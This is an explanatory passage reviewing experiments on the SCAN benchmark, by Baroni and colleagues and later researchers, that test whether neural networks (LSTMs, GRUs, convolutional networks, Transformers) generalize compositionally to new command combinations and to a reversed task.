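# Marco Baroni and colleagues' tests of whether SCAN failures extend to new splits and to translation

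## What SCAN tests and what the first experiments found

SCAN is a small artificial language of navigation commands, such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", in which each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. Brenden Lake of New York University and Marco Baroni of Facebook AI Research built it to test neural networks for compositional generalization, the ability to handle a new combination correctly by knowing its parts and the rules for combining them. For example, someone who has just learned the made-up verb "to dax" can "dax twice" without having seen an example of it. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, reported that recurrent networks, then the dominant technology in machine translation, could not do the equivalent in SCAN, though they handled other new commands almost perfectly.

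Four later papers tested how far that failure extends, and Baroni co-wrote three of them. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) kept the task but tested new combinations of words on which the network had been thoroughly trained. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni, Weston, Cho and Kiela (2018) reversed the task, from actions to commands. Dessì and Baroni (2019) tested a different kind of network in *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*. The fourth paper, *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* (2021), moves to translation between natural languages. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov wrote it, and they thank Baroni for feedback.

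### How a command becomes a sequence of actions

The input vocabulary has 13 words. Four are action verbs, or primitives: "jump", "walk", "run" and "look". The other nine are "turn", "left", "right", "opposite", "around", "twice", "thrice", "and" and "after". The output vocabulary has six actions: JUMP, WALK, RUN, LOOK, LTURN (turn left) and RTURN (turn right).

Fixed rules translate each command into a sequence of actions. A primitive on its own becomes the matching action. Adding "left" puts one left turn before the action, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" means two turns and then the action, while "around" means four turns with the action after each, so the agent turns a full circle. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. Two phrases joined by "and" are carried out in the order written, but if they are joined by "after", the second is carried out first.

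So "jump around right" is a right turn and a jump, four times over:

RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP

"Jump opposite left after walk around left" takes a little more work. The part before "after" is LTURN LTURN JUMP. The part behind it is LTURN WALK, four times over. Since "after" reverses the order, the walking comes first:

LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP

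"Turn" is slightly odd, because it contributes no action beyond the turning itself. "Turn around left" is just four left turns.

SCAN's grammar has 34 basic phrases, from "jump" to "turn around right". Each can stand alone or take "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102 phrases. A command is either one of these phrases or two of them joined by "and" or "after", so there are 102 + 2 × 102² = 20,910 commands. (Chaabouni and colleagues mistakenly give the figure as "around 27k".) The longest commands have nine words, and the longest action sequences have 48 steps.

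### Training and scoring

A SCAN experiment begins with a split, which divides the commands into a training set and a test set. The network trains on commands paired with the correct actions, then has to produce the actions for test commands it has never seen. If the experimenter picks the test commands at random, the network will have trained on commands similar to nearly all of them. If the experimenter instead holds back a whole class of commands, the network can succeed only by making one particular generalization.

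An answer counts as correct only if the entire action sequence matches, so a network that gets 47 of 48 actions right receives no credit for that command. Guessing therefore rarely works, and Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, puts chance accuracy on the harder splits at practically zero.

All the networks in these experiments are sequence-to-sequence networks. One part, the encoder, reads the command, and another part, the decoder, writes the actions. In a recurrent network the encoder reads one word at a time and carries a state forward, so that the state after word $t$ is

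$$h_t = f_E(h_{t-1}, w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the vector of numbers standing for that word and $f_E$ is a function whose details the network learns. The decoder starts from the encoder's last state. At each step it updates its own state from the previous one and from the action it has just produced, and then picks the next action. LSTMs and GRUs, the common types of recurrent network, add learned gates that regulate how much old information to keep and how much new information to let in. Many designs also add attention, which gives the decoder a weighted mixture of all the encoder's states at every step, where the plain version has only the last one to work from.

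The later papers also use convolutional networks and Transformers. A convolutional network processes a sequence in fixed-width windows of a few words and connects distant words by stacking layers of these windows. In a Transformer, every position can draw directly on every other through self-attention, an attention mechanism within the sequence. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, note that this makes distant words as easy to relate as neighbouring ones, but that a Transformer has no built-in way to represent order and needs explicit information about position.

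### The 2018 results

Lake and Baroni tested only recurrent networks. They trained 180 designs, varying the type of recurrent unit, the size, the number of layers, the use of attention and the amount of dropout (switching units off at random during training). They trained each design five times from different random starting points, with 100,000 presentations of training commands per run. The table gives the best result on each split and the result of the design that did best overall, a two-layer LSTM without attention.

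| Split | Test commands | Best design for the split | Best design overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 20% of all commands | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Length | the 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% | 13.8% |
| Turn left | all longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% | 90.0% |
| Jump | all longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% | 0.08% |

The best overall design scored above 99.5% on its training commands in each of these experiments, so the low figures are not due to a failure to learn the training data. The third column shows whichever design had the highest test accuracy, so it is a fairly generous estimate of what these designs could do under this training.

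On the random split, the network generalized from surprisingly little data. When Lake and Baroni cut the training set to 4% of the commands, roughly 840 examples, the network got about 93% of the rest right. With 2% it got about 54%, and with 1% about 5%. But the test commands were made of familiar pieces. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" is new as a whole, yet each half appears 83 times elsewhere in the full training set. Even with 2% coverage, every test phrase without a conjunction appeared in training, eight times on average.

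On the length split, the training set contained all 16,990 commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set contained all the longer ones. The test commands used only familiar words and constructions. The networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni prevented the decoder from stopping before the correct length, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the design that did best on this split. It rose only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the best overall design, so stopping early cannot be the whole explanation.

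The last two rows contrast most sharply. In the jump split, the training set contains every command without "jump", plus "jump" on its own. Lake and Baroni repeated "jump" until it made up about a tenth of all training presentations. The test set contains every longer command with "jump" in it, which comes to 7,706 when calculated from the grammar. In a typical run, the best overall design got two right: "jump and run opposite right" and "jump and walk around left thrice". Both begin with "jump" unmodified, as it appeared in training.

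The turn-left split has the same form as the jump split, with "turn left" as the command that appears only alone in training, but the networks mostly succeeded on it. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs. LTURN occurs throughout the turn-left training data, for instance in the answer to "walk left and jump left", so the networks saw many examples of where a left turn can occur in a sequence. In the jump split, JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". The inputs differ too, because "turn" also appears in commands such as "turn right twice" and "left" in commands such as "walk left", whereas "jump" appears in no other training command.

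### Generalization without rules

A systematic rule applies in the same way to every item of the right type. For example, the rule for "twice" would translate "x twice" as the translation of x written twice, whatever x is. A network with this rule could translate "jump twice" as soon as it learned what "jump" means. Lake and Baroni concluded that their networks had no such rules. They argued that the networks succeed when they can recombine familiar pieces, but fail when the task requires a systematic rule.

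The errors on the turn-left split, where accuracy was high, support this reading. In a typical run the network made 45 mistakes, all on conjunctions in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". A network that had learned the rule for "and" would probably not get the first right and the second wrong.

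SCAN bears on a much older dispute. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* against neural networks as models of the mind, on the ground that thought is systematic. In Fodor's example, anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They attributed this to the combinatorial structure of mental representations, whose parts can be rearranged by rules. Connectionist models, the neural networks of the time, do not require such a structure. A model might handle both sentences, but nothing in its design would guarantee that if it could handle one, it could handle the other. SCAN makes it possible to measure how far networks fall short of this systematicity, at least in a miniature language.

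### The new-word objection

Lake and Baroni themselves pointed out a weakness in the jump result as evidence that models don't combine words by rule. During training, "jump" appears in only one command, while "walk", "run" and "look" each appear in thousands of different commands. They suspected that people could handle this, but acknowledged that the setup is arguably "too opaque" for a computational model, which might have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.

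Baroni made the point more strongly a year later, arguing that a learner in this position could reasonably conclude that "jump" has a different distribution from the other verbs and not extend it to new contexts. Some words do behave this way. "Hello" usually stands alone, so a student of English would be right not to say "hello around left". Bastings and colleagues also observe that nothing in the training data marks "jump" as a verb. Chaabouni and colleagues add that, strictly speaking, nothing in the data rules out JUMP as the correct answer to "jump twice".

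If that is what went wrong, the network may have failed to learn a word rather than to combine words. Loula and colleagues describe the jump failure as closer to the problem of quickly learning a good embedding for a new word, that is, a good vector to represent it. Lake and Baroni's measurements fit this diagnosis, because a network that generalizes by similarity cannot apply what it has learned about other words to a new word that resembles none of them. They compared the encoder's final states for different commands by cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15.

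Later work gives the objection some further support. *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling* (2021) describes LSTMs with an added mechanism that translates individual words using a learned lexicon. Most versions reached 99% on the jump split in at least one run. By then several specialized methods had solved that split, although it remained hard for conventional networks. This support isn't decisive, because a built-in lexicon provides not only knowledge of one verb but also a way to treat words as separable units, which is a good part of what composition requires.

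Lake and Baroni tried to address the objection in 2018. They added a few longer "jump" commands to the training set to give the network evidence that the word combines like the others. Accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with 8 such commands, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. They took the gradual rise as a sign that missing evidence about "jump" was not the whole problem, because a learner with rules should go from getting none of the commands right to getting them all right once it knows what kind of word "jump" is.

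That reply seems only partly successful. Eight examples should be plenty for recognizing a verb, so 38.3% does look like a poor result. But each added command also gives the network more practice with the word itself. One would expect a slow climb whether the network was gradually learning a usable embedding for "jump" or accumulating separate cases without any rule, and the two explanations are hard to distinguish as long as the test word is new. Loula and colleagues therefore removed the new word and held out a combination, "around right", whose two words had each appeared many times in training in other combinations.

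## Combining familiar words in new ways

In SCAN, "left" and "right" modify a verb, while "around" and "opposite" modify the direction. Loula and colleagues could therefore test learners by withholding a single pairing, "around right", from training. A learner that can carry out "walk left", "walk right" and "jump around left" has enough information to work out "jump around right".

SCAN has 12 templates, or command patterns, that contain a direction. Six of them have an open slot for a primitive, written here as P:

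| Template | With "left" | With "right" |
|---|---|---|
| P left / right | LTURN P | RTURN P |
| P opposite left / right | LTURN LTURN P | RTURN RTURN P |
| P around left / right | LTURN P, four times | RTURN P, four times |

The other six have "turn" in place of the primitive. The two columns mirror each other exactly, and a network that had learned this symmetry could fill in any missing cell.

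### Four withheld combinations

Loula and colleagues used the design that did best overall in the 2018 study, a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer and 50% dropout. They also tried the best design with attention, which did worse in every experiment. Each run had 100,000 training presentations, enough for near-perfect accuracy on the training commands, and they averaged five runs per condition. They dropped the matching "turn" command from both training and test sets, for instance "turn around right" when they withheld "P around right". This consistently raised accuracy, so the scores, if anything, overstate the network's ability.

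The first experiment compared four conditions. In each, the test set contained every command that included the withheld phrase, and the training set contained the rest.

| Withheld | Test commands | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| jump around right | 1,173 | 98.43% ± 0.54 |
| P right | 4,476 | 23.49% ± 8.09 |
| P opposite right | 4,476 | 47.62% ± 17.72 |
| P around right | 4,476 | 2.46% ± 2.68 |

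The last row is the around-right split that later papers use. Failure on this split can't be due to unfamiliar words. The grammar implies that "around" occurs in 4,785 of the 15,225 training commands and "right" in 8,670, though the two never occur together in one phrase.

The first and last rows show that the network could extend "around right" to a new verb but couldn't build the phrase out of "around" and "right". In both conditions, the network was tested on "jump around right", which it hadn't seen in training. In the first, it had trained on "walk around right", "run around right" and "look around right", and it succeeded almost every time. In the last, it hadn't trained on "around right" with any verb, and it nearly always failed.

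"P opposite right" is the same kind of problem but has a shorter answer. Accuracy was much higher, though it varied a lot between runs. Loula and colleagues suggest memory plays a part, since the network has to keep count of the repetitions.

The network scored lower on "P right" than on "P opposite right", even though "P right" requires only one turn, so memory doesn't explain the result. The length split had already shown that these networks have trouble producing sequences longer than those in training, but here the missing phrase is the shortest of its kind, and the network was trained on longer ones such as "run opposite right" and "run around right". The condition is still harder than it looks, because "turn right" is also missing from training. "Right" therefore occurs only after "opposite" or "around", and no training command calls for a single right turn. The network has to infer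 what "right" means on its own entirely from the parallel with "left".

In the around-right split, the network correctly carried out "jump right after walk around right", which requires first walking in a full circle with four right turns. But when given "walk around right" alone, it made one of the four turns to the left. The turn-left errors showed the same kind of inconsistency.

### How many examples the network needs

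The second experiment tested how many verbs the network must see in the "P around right" template before it can handle a new one. The test set was always the commands containing "jump around right". The training set either left out the template or included it with "look", with "look" and "walk", or with "look", "walk" and "run". Each verb added roughly 1,100 commands to the training set.

After training on the "around right" template with only one verb, as in "look around right", the network carried out "jump around right" with almost perfect accuracy, although it had never seen "jump" in that template.

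In the third experiment, Loula and colleagues thinned out that one filler. Starting from the training set with no fillers, they added 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 randomly chosen commands with "look around right". Accuracy on "jump around right" rose gradually, reached about 70% with 64 added commands and peaked at 512. (The text names "look" as the verb in the added commands, while the figure caption names "walk". Nothing hangs on this, because the two verbs occur in exactly the same kinds of commands.)

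Loula and colleagues call this sample efficiency "quite impressive", but they conclude from the slow improvement that the network had no general rule and was accumulating evidence for specific cases. Lake and Baroni had interpreted the slow improvement with added "jump" commands in much the same way.

### Does a gradual rise rule out a rule?

The smooth curve does not by itself show that accuracy rises gradually within a run, because it averages five runs, each with its own random sample of added commands. If accuracy jumped from near zero to near 100% in every run, but at 16 commands in one and 128 in another, the average would still climb smoothly. One would have to look at the runs separately to tell a sudden jump from a gradual rise.

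Adding more commands also gives the networks more practice with the phrase, as it did for "jump". If training draws evenly from all commands, a single added command comes up about seven times in 100,000 presentations. With 64 added commands the phrase comes up about 420 times, and with 512 about 3,250 times. These networks learn by many small adjustments, so seven presentations may be too few to learn anything about "around right", whether as a rule or as a special case. A cleaner test would present one "look around right" command as often as the 512 commands combined and see whether accuracy still depends on the number of different commands.

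The network also learned more than "specific cases". All the added commands contained "look" and all the test commands contained "jump", so it could not have reached 70% accuracy by memorization alone. It seems to have learned the pattern "P around right", where P can be any familiar verb. This pattern is a kind of rule, but it is narrower than the rules for "around" and "right" from which it should follow.

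The evidence against those broader rules therefore comes mainly from the 2.46% accuracy with no examples and from the inconsistent errors. The shape of the curve adds little. All of this is evidence about behaviour, and *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025), a survey of such tests, stresses how hard it is to infer anything about a model's internal representations from its performance on SCAN.

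### Does the training data require left and right to be alike?

In the around-right split, "around" is always followed by "left" in training, so the training commands do not strictly determine what "around right" means. They are all consistent with "around" itself meaning "turn left and act, four times" and the next word being redundant. They are also consistent with "around right" being an idiom with its own meaning.

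Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022), in *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, propose two conditions under which a network can learn to extend a pattern to a new word. First, the pattern must occur with enough different words that it doesn't look like an idiom. Second, there must be enough evidence that the new word is equivalent to the ones already seen in the pattern, such as their occurring in many of the same contexts. They count the around-right split as meeting the second condition, since "left" and "right" share contexts such as "walk left/right" and "jump opposite left/right". But "around" occurs with only one direction in the training data, which is weak evidence that it works with every direction.

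Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) set a stricter standard in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They call a test fair if a simple baseline learner could solve it perfectly from the training data. This learner knows how the parts of an expression fit together and memorizes what each operation does with each input. It is sure to succeed only if the training data show every operation with every possible input. By this standard the around-right split is unfair, because the learner would not have memorized what "around" does with "right".

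Taken literally, though, the standard would also make it unfair to test "jump around right" after training on the other three verbs, since the learner has no entry for that combination either. The LSTM scored 98.43% on that test, so a network can do well on a test that is unfair in this sense.

In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) object that the standard is too strict a requirement, because people readily understand sentences in which a familiar structure appears in a new role. This seems right, but people are not flawless at such tasks. Baroni's slides for the talk *Artificial neural networks and the challenge of compositional generalization* describe a small study in which about 20 participants learned commands made of invented words. Their average accuracy fell from 88% to 65% on the hardest combinations.

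The split is best seen as a test of what a learner assumes when the data leaves a gap. A person would probably assume that left and right work the same way. The LSTM's reported error doesn't fit any sensible alternative assumption. If it had learned that "around" means left turns, it would have produced four of them, not one.

### More varied training data

Several later studies found that changing the training data helps greatly, even when the changes don't fill the gap. This suggests that the networks' assumptions are not fixed by their design.

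In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) added new verbs to the training set of the jump split, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same grammar as "walk". They removed other commands so that the training set did not grow. "Jump" still appeared only on its own, and the test set stayed the same. Both LSTMs and Transformers improved as the number of verbs rose, until they reached near-perfect accuracy. With enough verbs, a Transformer did well when trained on only 2,000 commands, less than a fifth of the original number.

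The new verbs had to appear in a range of commands. In one unsuccessful version, 10% of the verbs had 500 longer commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. Patel and colleagues also found that the vector for "jump" moved closer to the other verbs' vectors as the number of verbs grew, which fits the new-word objection.

Adding vocabulary also helps models combine familiar words. Jiang and colleagues copied existing words under new names, so that "walk left twice" might also appear as "walk0 left twice", with a matching new action in the answer. With 15 new words, their LSTM's accuracy rose from 10.33% to 97.67% on the around-right split, but only from 0.58% to 3.34% on the jump split. This difference supports Loula and colleagues' view that the two splits pose different problems.

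Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, took the method further with a Transformer:

| Training data | Jump split | Around-right split |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.49% | 19.86% |
| 2 times augmentation | 77.37% | 73.02% |
| 20 times augmentation | 99.68% | 99.38% |

The variety of the training examples mattered more than their number. When Zhou and colleagues cut the most varied of the augmented around-right sets in this table down to the size of the smaller one, accuracy was still 96.09%. Adding more examples of the original kinds of commands seems to help little. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that a Transformer trained on ten examples of each sentence type scored 9.4% on the around-right split, and one trained on all the data scored only 20.4%.

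The augmentation may supply the missing evidence about "around". Zhou and colleagues' procedure copies any word that appears in a command exactly when a particular action appears in the answer. "Left" and "right" meet this condition, as the verbs do, so the new vocabulary should include directions such as "left1". The network would then see "around" with many directions, a variety that the original split lacks.

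But that explanation doesn't fit another of their experiments. They copied the whole vocabulary 200 times, so that each copy of the training set was a separate language with its own "around", "left" and "right". Every copy had the same gap as the original, and the original "around" still appeared only with "left". Accuracy on the around-right split still rose to 95.50%. Zhou and colleagues argue that a larger and more varied dataset makes it harder to memorize commands one by one, which pushes the network towards the underlying rules. Whatever the mechanism, the original commands evidently contained enough of an analogy between left and right for a standard network to use, at least under different training conditions.

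The benefit of variety also seems specific to the type of item the network must generalize. Moisio and colleagues built 120 variants of SCAN, nearly all of similar size, and varied the number of verbs, modifiers like "opposite" and "around", and larger patterns that reorder whole phrases. In each category, they showed the network one item only in a single simple command, then tested that item in longer ones. Transformers scored around 0–3% when the relevant category had little variety. When it had a lot, they scored roughly 60–90%, and new structures were no harder than new verbs. Variety in other categories had mixed effects. When there were already 90 extra verbs, adding 90 modifiers lowered accuracy on "jump" from 93% to 76%, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

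### Measuring variety with entropy

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, put a number on this variety. The entropy of a distribution over verbs is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of cases in which verb $v$ occurs. It measures, in bits, how unpredictable the verb is. If only one verb ever occurs, $H = -1 \times \log_2 1 = 0$. Two equally frequent verbs give $-2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{2} = 1$ bit, and four give $-4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} = 2$ bits. Wold and colleagues used eight verbs, so their maximum was 3 bits.

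All the commands join two phrases with "and" or "after". If the restricted verb is "jump", it never occurs in the first phrase of an "and" command in training, but always does in the test. For "after" commands, the restriction applies to the second phrase. The experimenters varied the entropy of the verbs in the other phrase, where "jump" does occur in training. At 0 bits, that phrase always contains "jump", and at 3 bits, each of the eight verbs appears there equally often.

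They raised the entropy in two ways. One kept all eight verbs available and made "jump" gradually less dominant, with 6,000 training commands at every level. The other started with "jump" alone and added verbs one at a time. Recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers all did poorly at low entropy, including at 1 bit, and well near the maximum. Transformers trained on 3,000 commands performed about as well as those trained on 6,000, so the number of distinct commands does not explain the trend. A fourth network, designed to treat verbs as interchangeable, solved the task at every level.

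Difficulty depended on more than entropy, however. At 2 bits, the Transformer scored close to 100% with all eight verbs but only about 80% with four. In the eight-verb case, "jump" filled the phrase about 63% of the time and the other seven verbs shared the rest, so additional verbs seem to have helped even when they appeared rarely.

Wold and colleagues consider their results consistent with the 2018 experiments, in that networks use familiar words in new ways more readily when the overall pattern is frequent in training. Their numbers don't apply directly to those experiments, though. Loula and colleagues' LSTM generalized almost perfectly with only one filler in the "P around right" template, where the verbs have an entropy of 0 bits. This is probably because "jump" had appeared alongside "look" in every other template and on both sides of "and", whereas Wold and colleagues kept their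 restricted verb off one side entirely.

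## Whether the failure depends on the task's direction or the network

The first SCAN experiments all trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions. The failures might therefore come from the direction of the task or from the type of network. Bastings and colleagues reversed the direction, and later studies used other types of network.

### A shortcut through SCAN

A network can carry out a SCAN command almost word by word, with little need to remember what it has already written. For "walk left and jump twice", it can write the two actions for "walk left" and then write JUMP twice. It does have to count repetitions, and "after" requires it to start with the second phrase. But each command has only one correct answer, so the next action never depends on an earlier choice.

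Bastings and colleagues predicted from this that attention should always help, because it can keep track of the current place in the command. They also predicted that a decoder with a strong memory for its own output might do worse on new combinations, because it can learn accidental patterns in the training answers.

Reversing the task removes the shortcut. In the reversed version, called NACS, the network reads actions and writes a command. LTURN WALK JUMP could come from "walk left and jump" or "jump after walk left", and the scoring accepts any command that produces the given actions. But the correct conjunction depends on which phrase the network wrote first, since "walk left" must be followed by "and" and "jump" by "after".

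In terms of probability, if $X$ is the command and $Y$ the action sequence, then

$$p(X \mid Y) \propto p(Y \mid X)\,p(X)$$

The first factor on the right is simple because the command determines the actions. The second is the probability of the command as a sequence of words, in which each word's probability depends on the words before it.

### Hiding the previous output

To test the predictions, Bastings and colleagues removed part of the decoder. In their networks with attention, the decoder's state at step $i$ is

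$$s_i = f(e_{y_{i-1}}, c_i, s_{i-1})$$

where $e_{y_{i-1}}$ is the vector for the previous output word, $c_i$ is the mixture of encoder states that attention supplies, and $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's previous state. The same word vector also feeds directly into the choice of the next word. The ablated version lacks both connections. It still has its own state, so it can count, but it receives no information about which word came before.

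The table shows the average accuracy of a GRU with attention over three runs.

| Split | SCAN, intact | SCAN, output hidden | NACS, intact | NACS, output hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 51.2% |
| Length | 18.1% | 17.8% | 17.2% | 2.0% |
| Turn left | 59.1% | 90.8% | 55.9% | 16.9% |
| Jump | 12.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the random split, hiding the output made no difference to accuracy on SCAN but roughly halved it on NACS. A perfect score on SCAN's random split is therefore little evidence that a network can handle tasks in which its earlier choices matter. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* also suggests that this split may test only the weakest of three levels of systematicity, in which every word of a new sentence appears in a position it has already occupied in training.

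The turn-left result fits the second prediction, since the GRU did much better on SCAN without access to its previous output. However, the intact GRU's results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation was 16.8 points), and Lake and Baroni's LSTM had already reached 90.0% with access to its previous output, so this access can hurt performance but doesn't necessarily.

The prediction failed for the GRU on the jump split, where its accuracy fell from 12.5% to 0.7%. Reversing the task didn't help either, as the intact GRU's accuracy fell from 12.5% to zero. So the jump failure is not limited to translating commands into actions.

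The 2018 finding was that networks stop too early on long answers. In the NACS length test, the long sequence is the input, and the answer is never longer than nine words, a length that also occurs in training. The GRU still got only 17.2% right, so its trouble with length isn't confined to writing long sequences.

Bastings and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which a few longer "jump" commands are added to the training set. A single added command raised the intact GRU's accuracy on SCAN to 58.2%, and 32 raised it to 99.6%. This favours the new-word objection more than the 2018 results did, since the GRU needed only one example of "jump" in a longer command to get most of the test right. On NACS, accuracy reached only 5.5% with one added command and 42.0% with 32.

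Baroni and colleagues argue that NACS is closer than SCAN to practical tasks such as translation. When they hid the previous output in English–French translation, the GRU lost 1.9 BLEU points in one direction and 1.6 in the other. BLEU measures how far a translation overlaps with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the previous output available, the scores were 32.1 and 37.5, so the loss was small compared with the drop on NACS. The measures differ, though, because a partly correct translation can raise the BLEU score, while only fully correct answers count on NACS.

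The criticism applies mainly to successes on SCAN. If SCAN allows a shortcut, a high score may not mean much, but a network that fails the jump split has failed despite the shortcut.

### A convolutional network

Dessì and Baroni took a convolutional network built for translation and trained it on SCAN without changing its design. The network had attention and, like the LSTMs, received 100,000 training examples. Its best configurations averaged 69.2% on the jump split and 56.7% on the around-right split over five runs, while the best LSTMs had scored 1.2% and 2.46%. It also solved the random split and came close to solving turn-left. On the length split it scored near 0%, because it learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence and was never trained on positions past the end of the longest training answer.

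The two networks weren't compared on quite equal terms. The LSTM had only about a quarter as many parameters as the best convolutional network. Matching their sizes is difficult because shallow convolutional networks could not handle even the random split, and deep LSTMs are hard to train. Dessì and Baroni also explored about 2,500 configurations, compared with 180 designs in the 2018 study, which gave them more chances to find a good one. But a single configuration reached 60.67% on jump and 53.25% on around-right, so the convolutional network's large advantage doesn't depend on choosing a different network for each split.

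Dessì and Baroni found that the network's errors were spread fairly evenly over the command words. If its accuracy had fallen between 0% and 100% because it had learned some rules and missed others, such as "twice" but not "thrice", its errors would have clustered on commands with "thrice". The network carried out "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right". In the jump split, it carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". Since "walk" and "run" occur in exactly the same kinds of commands, no rule of SCAN separates the successes from the failures.

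The network could have had the right rules and applied them unreliably. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* points out that a model may have systematic representations and still be unable to use them. Stopping early on "walk around right" does look more like an error in applying the rule than a misunderstanding of "right". But the same network was essentially perfect on the random split, which also contains long answers, so it would have to be unreliable only on the new combinations. That makes the explanation less convincing, though accuracy scores alone can't rule it out.

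### Window width

Dessì and Baroni expected wide windows to help, since a wide window can take in a whole template at once. They varied the width in the encoder and the decoder from one to five positions. On the random split, wider windows were better in both, and the jump split showed roughly the same trend. On around-right, the widest encoder was again best, but the best decoder had a width of one. Accuracy with that decoder was higher than the best result on the jump split.

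This surprised them, because an "around" answer repeats an action four times and would seem to require access to more of the earlier output. They had no explanation, but Bastings and colleagues' second prediction suggests one. A decoder with a width of one can't use a stretch of its earlier output, so it has less chance to learn how answers usually continue. In the around-right training data, every "around" answer continues with left turns. Dessì and Baroni noticed that wider decoders tended to substitute actions, such as a left turn for a right one, while narrow decoders tended to leave parts out, such as making three turns instead of four.

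The evidence for this explanation is limited. The explanation fits the around-right results here and the turn-left results in the GRU experiment. But on the jump split, the convolutional network did best with wide windows, and the GRU did worse without access to its previous output.

### Productive without being compositional

In his 2019 review, Baroni concluded that neural networks can be productive without being compositional, meaning that they can handle an open-ended range of new expressions without using systematic rules. The convolutional network's score of 69.2% shows that it generalized, but a network with the correct rules should have scored 100%.

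Baroni also drew on an experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Wikipedia text and tested them on choosing the correct verb form in nonsense sentences. In Italian the network was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 88.4% for people. Later work found that a few units in the network tracked whether the subject was singular or plural, and that these units were strongly connected to others that responded to sentence structure. Networks could apparently learn a good deal of grammar and still fail on SCAN. Baroni found this surprising because earlier critics had assumed that networks without rules would handle language poorly.

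The argument depends on the error analysis as well as the scores, because people also make mistakes on such tasks. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught a small invented language to 25 people, who then answered 80.7% of new commands correctly. But their mistakes often followed a pattern. In about a quarter of them, for example, people treated every word as a primitive and translated it into exactly one symbol. The convolutional network's mistakes showed no comparable pattern.

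### Conflicting results for the Transformer

Chaabouni and colleagues found that an unmodified Transformer scored 3.4% on jump but 97.6% on around-right, the two hardest splits. It did far worse than the convolutional network on jump and far better on around-right. These results are further evidence that the two splits pose different problems.

The jump score has stayed low. The basic Transformer in Lake and Baroni's 2023 paper scored 0.73%, and Zhou and colleagues' Transformer did little better without augmentation. The around-right score has been less consistent, at 48.87% in the 2023 paper and about 20% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

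The Transformer in the 2025 paper *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* did hardly any better on around-right, even with the aid of a program that searched the training commands for recurring templates and replaced some words with numbered slots. The Transformer worked with the slots, and the program then put the original words back. With the same aid, accuracy on jump was 47.8%.

Several differences might explain the gap between 97.6% and 20%:

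- **Training length.** Chaabouni and colleagues trained for 250 epochs, or passes through the training data, and the 2025 study for 30. With 15,225 training commands, that is about 3.8 million presentations compared with 460,000.
- **Tuning.** Chaabouni and colleagues tried many combinations of layers, attention heads and vector sizes, while the 2025 study used one fixed configuration.
- **Selection by test score.** Chaabouni and colleagues reported the configuration with the highest average test accuracy on each split. This shows that a Transformer can generalize in this way, but not that a typical one will.
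- **The templates.** With the verb replaced by a slot, "turn around right" and "walk around right" look alike, yet their answers have different structures. The 2025 paper itself mentions this as a source of errors.

None of these has been shown to be the cause. Selection by test score probably can't explain the whole gap, because the chosen configuration worked reliably, averaging 97.6% over three runs with a standard error of 1.5 points. Training length may matter, but the 2023 Transformer trained for 200 epochs and still got about half the commands wrong. Running the same configuration for 30 and 250 epochs would help separate these explanations.

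Differences in training length also complicate the comparison with recurrent networks. Chaabouni and colleagues' Transformer received about 38 times as many training presentations as Loula and colleagues' LSTM, and longer training might have changed how the LSTM generalized.

A high around-right score also doesn't show that a network treats left and right alike in general. The 2023 Transformer correctly executed about half of the around-right commands but none of those in the "P opposite right" split. The LSTM, by contrast, did far better on opposite-right than on around-right.

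### Teaching a network to combine words

In the same 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni describe a Transformer that passes these splits. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. Each problem, or episode, contained ten solved commands and two for the network to solve, all taken from the split's training set. In 95% of episodes, they shuffled the roles of "jump", "walk", "run", "look", "left" and "right", and separately shuffled the six actions, so the network had to work out what these words meant from the ten examples. Words such as "around" and "twice" kept their meanings.

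For the test, they restored the original meanings and again supplied ten examples from the training set. In the jump split, one of these examples was always "jump" on its own.

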